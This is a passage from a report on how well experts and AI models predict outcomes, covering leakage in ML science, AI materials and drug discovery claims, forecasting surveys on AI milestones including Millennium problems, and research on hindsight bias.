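where yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for everybody scores about 0. The best entries reached roughly 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. That was only slightly better than a conventional statistical model with four variables, three describing the mother at the child's birth and one taken from the data at age nine.

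One explanation is noise. Suppose that y = f(x) + ε, where x is everything in the data and ε is whatever the data cannot account for. Even a model that has learned f perfectly scores no more than

R² = 1 − Var(ε) / Var(y)

If 80% of the variation in an outcome is error that the data can't explain (ε), no method can explain more than 20% of the variation. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, but the lives of two families with identical records can differ greatly over the next six years.

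The challenge did not directly measure how accurate predictions could be. The data had about three times as many variables as families, so the teams may also have had too few examples to learn how the variables relate to the outcomes. But different methods tended to make large errors on the same families, so a better algorithm was unlikely to help much. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg et al., 2024) drew on later interviews with 40 of the families and traced the errors partly to events after the data ended, circumstances the questionnaires had not covered, and the limited number of families. It concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

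More data has helped with predicting a different outcome, death. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), Savcisens and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on Danish records covering millions of people to predict whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It was right about 78% of the time on a sample in which half had died, but deaths are much rarer in the population. If 2 in 100 people die and the model is equally accurate for those who die and those who survive, then among 10,000 people it would flag 156 of the 200 who die and 2,156 of the 9,800 who survive, so only about 7% of its warnings would be correct. The model is useful for studying risk in groups, but it does little to weaken the doubt about predicting one person's life.

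### How test answers slip into training

The organisers of the challenge kept the answers secret, but most scientists who use machine learning have the whole dataset on their own computer and can easily give the model information it should not have. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reviews from 17 fields in which other researchers had found such errors, which affected 329 papers.

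Leakage is a relationship in the data that helps a model predict the outcome in testing but won't exist when people use the model in practice. In one study that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, a model predicted high blood pressure from variables that included whether the patient took drugs for it. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 patients have high blood pressure, and 240 of those take the drugs. A model that only checks for the drugs is right about these 240 and all 700 healthy patients, an accuracy of 94%. But people who haven't been diagnosed don't take the drugs, so if a doctor used the model on them, it would classify them all as healthy and miss every case.

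Other forms of leakage are harder to spot. One picture of a patient may be in the training data and another in the test data. A model meant to predict the future may train on records from after the test period. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage and regard some as open research problems.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined civil war prediction in detail. Political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models were far better at this than logistic regression, an old method that turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so information from the test cases influenced the training data. Another paper used variables that were close stand-ins for war itself and reached almost perfect accuracy. Every paper in the review that claimed an advantage for complex models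 contained leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression, and nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers alone.

The authors call 329 a lower bound, but it doesn't measure how common leakage is, because they gathered existing complaints instead of sampling papers at random. Some of the underlying reviews are still worrying. One found pitfalls in 48 of 71 clinical epidemiology papers, and another found them in all 62 of the radiology papers it covered.

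Leakage does not undermine the main successes in protein structure or mathematics, which rest on CASP's blind tests and on proofs checked in Lean.

### New materials on paper and in the furnace

Materials scientists can calculate whether a crystal should be stable, but someone still has to make it. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable. DeepMind used a neural network to estimate the energy of each candidate, checked the promising ones with quantum-mechanical calculations, and added the results to the training data.

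"Stable" has a precise meaning here. If a compound has energy E per atom and the best mixture of competing materials with the same overall composition has energy E_mix, the compound is stable when

E − E_mix ≤ 0

because it then gains nothing by breaking up. This is a calculated property at a temperature of absolute zero. It doesn't tell a chemist how to make the compound or what to use it for.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the list of crystals predicted by DeepMind's GNoME and found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful all at once. Many were slight variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. Both sides can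 be right, because GNoME greatly extended the list of compounds calculated to be stable, which is what the DeepMind paper measured, while the public announcement encouraged people to think of them as discovered materials.

In a second paper, published the same day, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It mixed and heated powders, then identified the products with X-rays. The researchers described the compounds as novel. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

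Their main objection, which applied to about two-thirds of the claimed successes, concerned disorder. The predicted crystals gave every element its own set of positions. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, and the result may be a material that chemists already know. Heat favours this. If two elements share a position equally, the mixing lowers the free energy by

T × k × ln 2

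per shared position, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 kelvin this comes to about 0.06 electronvolts, enough to outweigh a small advantage of the ordered arrangement. A calculation at absolute zero leaves it out.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better, but said the project aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did carry out the experiments without help, but critics disputed the software's identification of the products. The critics had the stronger case on that point because they examined the products one by one.

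Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes newer systems for proposing materials and for running chemical experiments with robots, but says that experiments have still confirmed few AI discoveries. It attributes this partly to cost, since laboratories can test only a small fraction of what the models propose.

### Cells and a sum of two numbers

Biologists hope that a "virtual cell", a model trained on the gene activity of millions of cells, will predict what happens when they switch a gene on or off. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules and found that the models did not yet predict these effects better than the rules did (*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*).

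In the main test, laboratory researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The rival rule simply added the two single effects:

Δ_AB = Δ_A + Δ_B

where Δ is the change in the logarithm of another gene's activity. If raising gene A doubles that activity and raising gene B triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold increase for both together. It uses no data on pairs, and it cannot predict an interaction, in which two changes have more or less than their combined effect. All seven models nevertheless had larger errors. When the researchers looked specifically for interactions, none of the models did better than a rule that predicted no change whatever.

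Some modellers blamed the scoring measures. Most genes barely respond to most changes, so a cautious prediction close to the average gets a small error. Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that deep-learning models beat uninformative rules, such as predicting the average effect, on measures calibrated to separate real signal from noise. This objection is fair for some comparisons but less convincing for those with the additive rule, which contains information about the two genes.

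The word "yet" in the title means the doubt is about the models of 2025, not the goal. Stanford HAI lists several major releases from that year, including Evo 2 and STATE, and notes that current systems still require experimental validation. The doubt that these models can replace laboratory experiments therefore still holds.

### Drugs and deadlines

Companies have been more willing than academics to name dates. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs as well as Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. Isomorphic had none in trials by then, and in January 2026 he moved the target to the end of 2026. He was nearly right about the Millennium Prize Problems, but mathematical proofs, unlike drug trials, don't require volunteers or regulatory approval.

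Other companies had reached trials earlier, with mixed results. In 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner announced what they called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. The partner dropped it after Phase I, which tests mainly for safety. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment failed in 2023 in Phase II, which looks for signs that a drug works. In 2025 Insilico Medicine reported better results for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so the result is encouraging but far from proof that the drug works.

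Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) pooled trial results in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* Between 80 and 90% of the drugs passed Phase I, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed Phase II, which is typical, though the sample was very small. If success in Phase I rises from 50% to 85% and nothing else changes, a drug's overall chance of approval rises from perhaps 8% to 14%. That would be valuable, though most candidates would still fail. In its outlook for 2026, Drug Target Review also reports the concern that AI may shorten development without producing drugs that work better.

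As of July 2026 the FDA had approved no drug that AI discovered, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026). In December 2025 Takeda reported that the psoriasis pill zasocitinib had succeeded in Phase III, the final large trials. People disagree about whether to count it as discovered by AI, because its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

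In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel also forecast the share of sales of recently approved US drugs that would come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

| Year | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% |
| 2030 | 5% |
| 2040 | 25% |

Superforecasters were more optimistic about 2040, at 45%, which was unusual for this panel. Many cautious panellists pointed to how long trials and approval take. One wrote that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started Phase III, though zasocitinib had, if it counts as AI-discovered. Others doubted whether older statistical methods would qualify as AI, so the forecasters did not all interpret the question the same way.

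The 2027 figure is low, but reaching it still requires an approval soon and substantial sales within months. Without a drug that meets the definition, the share will be zero. The later forecasts are still open. A drug that enters Phase I in late 2026 would have to move unusually fast to add to sales in 2030, so most of the drugs that could bring the share to 5% are already in trials.

In People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026), the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt predicts that within a decade researchers could try a drug on 1,000 simulated patients before giving it to people. The structural biologist Daniela Rhodes calls that science fiction for now, because people react so differently to drugs and because trials have long focused on men. Levitt says the biggest obstacle is a shortage of clinical data. Neither expects simulations to replace trials on real patients.

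## How accurate are expert forecasts that were recorded in advance?

Hinton's remark about radiologists is famous because it turned out to be wrong. Journalists seldom return to unremarkable forecasts that came true, so memorable quotations can't show how often experts are mistaken. Measuring that requires asking many people the same question before anyone knows the answer, then recording and scoring every reply.

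### Scoring a forecast

Researchers often use the Brier score. A forecaster gives each event a probability p, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over N questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect Brier score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose someone gives 80% to one event, 30% to a second and 10% to a third, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which average to about 0.05. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

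Forecasters do best under this rule by saying what they really think. If an event has a true probability q, someone who says p can expect a score of

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The first part is zero only when p equals q. The second part comes from chance, and even a perfect forecaster can't avoid it. One bad score is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster, because an event with a 2% chance sometimes happens.

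Good forecasters also make large errors. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports results for ten people Metaculus had hired for their good records. Their median score on 157 questions was 0.0225, which is what a forecaster gets for giving 85% to the right answer. Their mean was much higher, at 0.1573, so they must have been confidently wrong on some questions.

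### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the answers to the 38 questions that had them by mid-2025.

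Four of the outcomes concerned AI abilities. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

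| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score.

Language models improved faster than people expected, which probably explains all four results, so these are not four independent mistakes. The Olympiad question was also biased toward an early surprise. A question about when something will happen can be resolved early only if the event happens early, so the first review of a tournament will include the fast results and leave out the slow ones. The three test-score questions had fixed dates and don't have this problem.

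The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and domain experts 60 times as much. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not come from general skepticism about new technology.

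Domain experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to assume that progress would continue at its past rate (trend extrapolation). The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

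Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The result is therefore less damaging to the forecasters than it sounds, and it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad medal.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers about their predictions three times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, from 2016. Her team contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, from October 2023. The team contacted people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and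 2,778 (15%) replied.

The researchers estimated when AI would reach milestones such as folding laundry or proving new theorems. A milestone counted as reached once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, which the surveys called "feasible". Each person judged only a few milestones. In 2016, each of the mathematical and scientific milestones in the table was judged by between 31 and 52 people, and in 2023 each milestone was judged by about 250.

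Grace's team turned each person's answers into a curve showing how the probability rises over time, then averaged the curves. The table gives the year the average reaches 50%.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | 2045 | Proving largely met, choosing unclear |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | by 2033 | Almost certainly met |
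| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem | not asked | 2050 | Met in September 2026 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 | 2035 | Unclear |

The Millennium milestone closely matches what OpenAI later did. It requires a system that receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and solves one "without more input from humans". *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems and that the model solved one. This happened three years after the survey, while the forecast was 27 years.

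The dispute with Buckmaster leaves some room to argue about whether the milestone's "without more input" condition was met. OpenAI said that neither its staff nor its agents had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The Riemann proof would not meet the milestone because Alpöge guided Claude for months.

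The date 2050 marks even odds, so researchers did allow for an earlier success. If the chance is the same every year and reaches 50% after 27 years, the chance of success within three years is

1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7%

This figure is rough because the real curves had other shapes. It suggests that the typical view was "unlikely soon" rather than "impossible".

The other rows need some judgement. OpenAI's October papers include theorems that top journals would surely want, but the best-known ones settle questions that mathematicians had already posed, so they don't show that a system can choose worthwhile theorems by itself. The Putnam uses problems with known solutions, and systems that prove famous open conjectures can very probably match the best students. Someone would have to build the virtual world and run the test. The 2023 respondents also gave even odds that, by 2042, AI could carry out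 a machine-learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference, which only reviewers can judge.

### Why the 2016 answers looked better than those of 2022

In 2023, the journalist and psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared the first two surveys with later events. His *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted six milestones too early and six too late, so they showed no bias in either direction.

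The second survey, in summer 2022, used the same questions, and 740 researchers replied. This time Alexander counted nine milestones that had arrived earlier than predicted and none late. None could have been late by 2023, because the earliest predicted date was 2024. The researchers had given eight of the nine early milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

Some of the errors were about what AI could already do. In 2022 the researchers expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, but three judges agreed that a program had met it in 2019 by beating a World Series of Poker champion. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and, in the judges' view, met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which the researchers expected AI to reach the milestones also hardly correlated with the order in which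 it did.

Alexander admits that his grading is open to dispute. In his table for the first survey, he graded AI as able to transcribe speech as well as a person by 2022, but in his table for the second, he graded it as still unable to. Even so, many such grades would have to change to make the 2022 predictions accurate.

Forecasters may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a moderately hard task, and give roughly the same number whenever they are asked. If a researcher says "six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and AI does the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, though the researcher reasoned the same way both times. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if everyone had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if everyone had kept to the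 same date.

Researchers' forecast dates for the mathematical milestones moved earlier between the two surveys. Alexander, who uses the median reply instead of Grace's averaged curves, gives 2066 as the date for publishable theorems in the first survey and 2037 in the second. The date for the Putnam competition moved from 2051 to 2027. The researchers had noticed that AI was getting better at mathematics, but their dates were still too late.

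Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023 Grace's team asked half of the respondents for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and asked the other half how likely this was within certain numbers of years. Both questions should lead to the same date, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. When the team asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date from both forms of the question combined moved from 2047 to 2116. Many respondents had probably never thought about the question before, so a date such as 2050 is probably not a considered judgement.

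### Forecasts that came close

Forecasters did much better on some questions about 2025. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by AI Digest in which 421 people predicted the best scores AI would reach that year.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
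| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because o3's result came out around the time of the survey. The organisers updated the figures they showed respondents several weeks after the survey opened, so some people were predicting a rise from 2% and others a rise from 24%.

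The respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, far earlier than Grace's researchers did. But respondents who gave later dates did about equally well on the tests, so optimism about the distant future doesn't explain the group's success.

The least accurate forecasts were for Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen people had written down for theirs. Some had argued that the test was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because these might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks.

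Outside the tests, the forecasts had a mixed record. The respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Older results point to a similar split between test scores and other measures. In 2019 the charity Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias, because the forecasters' underestimates of test scores cancelled out their overestimates of computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that some of those other measures were very informative about AI. For example, laboratories mostly use the supercomputers covered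 by the forecasts for physical simulations.

Between 2021 and 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting experiment that included the MATH benchmark. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, who worked for the forecasting company Hypermind, did so by more. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities most closely matched how often the predicted outcomes occurred.

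Forecasters underestimated test scores until about 2023, and a more recent case makes it doubtful that they have since learned from it. The research organisation METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long a human expert would need for them. In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median prediction of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. AI had reached 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR had measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the rise that the panel expected over eight months had happened within three weeks.

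Forecasters are most accurate when a test has a numerical score and a recent trend they can extrapolate. Famous open problems have neither, because partial progress on them isn't scored.

### The reasons behind low and high forecasts

Most surveys record only numbers, but LEAP also asks its members to explain them. For its question about the Millennium Prize Problems, the organisers compared the reasons of members who gave low probabilities with those of members who gave high ones. The answers show why members disagreed, and many of their reasons can now be checked against events.

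Forecasters who gave low estimates often started from a base rate of how fast people solve problems, much like the one Mayland calculated. Those who gave high estimates mostly ignored the human rate or said that AI would change it. They were right, because that rate can't be used to predict what happens when 10,000 AI agents also work on the problems.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it is correct, people were close to solving the problem anyway, and the base rate used by the low forecasters was misleading even about human mathematicians.

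Many forecasters who gave low probabilities also cited the Clay institute's two-year waiting period, which is why the 2027 question will resolve as no. They will score better on that question for a reason unrelated to AI's abilities. Judging LEAP's members by that score alone would reward some who were badly wrong about the mathematics.

Several panellists also gave low numbers because they thought that success would need "entirely new architectures" rather than language models, and some mentioned systems that combine neural networks with symbolic logic. Panellists who gave high numbers expected ordinary improvements to be enough if the models had tools such as Lean and worked with mathematicians. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in much this way.

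The architecture argument has almost completely failed, though a defender could say that a language model connected to Lean already combines a neural network with symbolic logic. For Navier–Stokes, The Pioneer reports only that OpenAI's model had been in training since late August and was much better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how novel the model's design was. But anyone who thought the current approach could not contribute to a Millennium problem was wrong.

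Forecasters who gave low estimates also wrote that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs". One expert granted that AI could get new results with known techniques, but thought these would be "very easy for top working mathematicians". The prediction about known techniques has held up fairly well, since the proofs of the Navier–Stokes result and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis both built on known methods. But top mathematicians had failed to get either result, so the expert was badly wrong about how easy they would be.

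Williams writes that in March 2026 Terence Tao said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that the Riemann hypothesis would require new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's proof doesn't refute this, because the chain of theta lifts that Claude suggested may be such a connection. Mathematicians will need time to understand the proof well enough to say. If it is, Tao was right about the problem, and the mistake was to assume that AI could not find the connection.

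Forecasters with high estimates relied heavily on test results, citing the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025 and the rising scores on FrontierMath. A mathematician on the panel replied that the Olympiad gives gifted students an afternoon to solve problems with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Others noted that AI solved fewer than 10% of FrontierMath's hardest tier. These objections were factually correct, but AI closed the gap between contest and research problems in about 14 months, from July 2025 to September 2026. The trend in test results was a better predictor than the objections, although forecasters could not have worked out from the 2025 scores how long the remaining step would take.

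A few panellists argued that training seems to limit these models to problems that people can already solve, because developers train them partly by rewarding correct answers, and somebody has to know which answers are correct. Proof checkers such as Lean weaken this argument because they can recognise a correct proof of a statement that no one has proved before. Forecasters who gave high estimates often mentioned that mathematics is easy to verify, and this was one of their best reasons.

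The two groups also trusted different authorities. High forecasters cited Hassabis's remark about DeepMind's progress. Low forecasters dismissed company statements or did not mention them, and one quoted Bridson instead. Hassabis was more accurate in this case, but he missed his deadline for drug trials, so this is not a reason to trust company forecasts in general. Still, he probably had private knowledge of DeepMind's progress, so outsiders who entirely ignored his remark missed useful evidence.

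These explanations are limited evidence because people may write down an argument that is easy to defend instead of the one that persuaded them. LEAP's organisers also describe what high and low forecasters commonly wrote without reporting how many people used each argument. Readers can therefore check whether a premise was true, but not how much it raised or lowered the forecasts.

### Did experts in the field do worse than experts in AI?

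The available forecasts provide little evidence about whether mathematicians or AI researchers underestimate AI more. Mathematicians might, since they know how hard the problems are but not how quickly the models improve. It could also be AI researchers, who may not understand what a proof requires.

The "domain experts" on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament were specialists in AI, not in mathematics. They did better than superforecasters on the four AI outcomes, and Steinhardt's predictions also did better on his questions. This suggests that knowing about AI helps forecasters, but it doesn't show how mathematicians would have done. Grace surveyed only AI researchers, and LEAP has no separate group of mathematicians. LEAP's expert groups gave similar answers to the Millennium question.

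Forecasts from mathematicians are available only as individual statements. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In 2023, AI researchers had given the same year for any long-standing problem of that kind. The two dates are not really comparable, because Tao was speaking in passing about one especially hard problem, gave no probability, and had more recent progress to go on.

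People who worked on the models were surprised too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said after the Navier–Stokes result that "we didn't expect it to solve any". He said this in retrospect, but hindsight bias usually makes people overstate how much they expected a result. Superforecasters had little reason to be surprised by then, because one Millennium problem had already been solved. According to Williams, they still gave only a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann proof followed in November.

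In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts when AI would match specialists on a test of virology knowledge. According to Epoch AI, the study showed that both biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much AI could help in biology. The study had no comparison group of AI researchers.

Grace's surveys offer weak evidence that people think their own work is especially hard to automate. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America expected machines to be able to replace surgeons in 41 years and AI researchers in about 124. In 2023, the team asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and they most often named computer and mathematical jobs. AI researchers may know the difficulties of their own job better than those of a surgeon's. Separating knowledge from bias would require asking mathematicians,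 biologists and AI researchers for dates in all three fields, then waiting for the results.

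## How can dated documents show that an achievement was thought impossible?

Surveys like those by Grace's team cover only a few achievements. For the rest, nobody asked the experts in advance, so the evidence is what they wrote beforehand or remember afterwards. Memory is easier to consult but less reliable, because people who know how something turned out are bad at remembering what they used to think.

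### How a known outcome changes memory

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this problem. In one, students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented an outcome as the true one, a different outcome for each group, so three of these groups got a false ending. The table shows the average probabilities for the war, with 20 students in each group.

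| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, then a settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the test with other students and with three more events, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Reading an ending raised its probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He also expressed the effect in odds:

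odds with the ending = L × odds without it

Hindsight multiplied the odds people gave an outcome by about 2 on average, with a range of 1.2 to 3.5. If a result seemed 5% likely in advance, doubling the odds makes it look about 10% likely, and multiplying them by 3.5 makes it look about 16% likely. The factor tended to be larger for less likely outcomes, so hindsight distorts judgment most when the result is surprising.

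The students also rated how much each fact in the account mattered. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who thought the British had won rated it 5.78 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. A scholar who reads old papers after a success has the same difficulty, because the sentences that fit the outcome stand out.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helps. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, but knowing an ending still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points on average. He then asked 94 students to guess other students' answers. Those who knew an ending gave it a probability 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Scientists do much the same when they say, after a breakthrough, what "the field" had expected.

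People misremember even their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao, and 15 of his visit to the Soviet Union. Later they asked the students, without warning, to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, compared with 67% after two weeks. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened.

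For events that the students believed had happened, a straight line summarised the typical answers, in per cent:

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

On this line, someone who had rated an event at 10% would later remember rating it at about 58%. The figure is rough because unlikely events seldom happened, so the low end of the line is based on little data.

### Experiments that seem obvious afterwards

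In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested whether scientific results have the same effect on people. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that all participants read how an experiment worked. Some also learned the result, while others considered it only as a possibility. Those who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to recur in a repeat of the experiment. Asking them to explain how the opposite could have happened reduced the bias but did not remove it.

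Later researchers have mostly confirmed these findings, with exceptions. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one repetition of the 1977 work, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knew the result thought it more predictable than about 66% of the others did.

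Attempts to repeat the 1975 paper's result have been less consistent. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication from 2021, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed ones from 2024 and 2025. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports the bias both in people's memory of their own estimates and in comparisons between people. Munnich and colleagues found little sign of it among 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, but they suspect they removed the bias by asking everyone to explain an alternative result before rating their surprise.

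People can also misremember their forecast even while feeling that the event was unforeseeable. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as 12.6 points less foreseeable after learning them than before, the opposite of the usual finding, but their memories of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards what happened. Someone who sincerely says that nobody saw a result coming may therefore still misremember their own earlier opinion.

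Most participants in these experiments were students, who had no reputation at stake and knew little about the events. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) reported that experts, including intelligence analysts, showed the same pattern in similar tests. The author also tried one of the experiments on a few analysts, and the results leaned the same way but were not clear-cut. As a check, he recommended asking whether the opposite outcome would have been a surprise.

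### Publicity pushes the other way

Hindsight bias makes a success look more predictable than it was. Because this bias tends to make scientists forget that they doubted a result, an admission of doubt is more believable. But developers have a reason to exaggerate earlier doubts, because a result is more impressive if everyone had thought it impossible.

DeepMind's announcement of AlphaFold 2, by Hassabis and colleagues, is a mild example. Its title calls the problem a "50-year-old grand challenge", and its last paragraphs say it was far beyond science's reach when Anfinsen posed it. That may be fair about 1972, but it isn't evidence of what anyone expected in 2019. The announcement also quotes John Moult, who recalled "wondering if we'd ever get there". But he was looking back on a whole career, and his wondering doesn't show that he thought a solution was impossible.

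Other people have motives too. A beaten competitor looks better, and a journalist has a better story, if nobody could have foreseen the winner's method. Critics of AI companies may prefer to call the result inevitable. These errors may not cancel out, because their size and direction vary from speaker to speaker.

### A procedure for searching old documents

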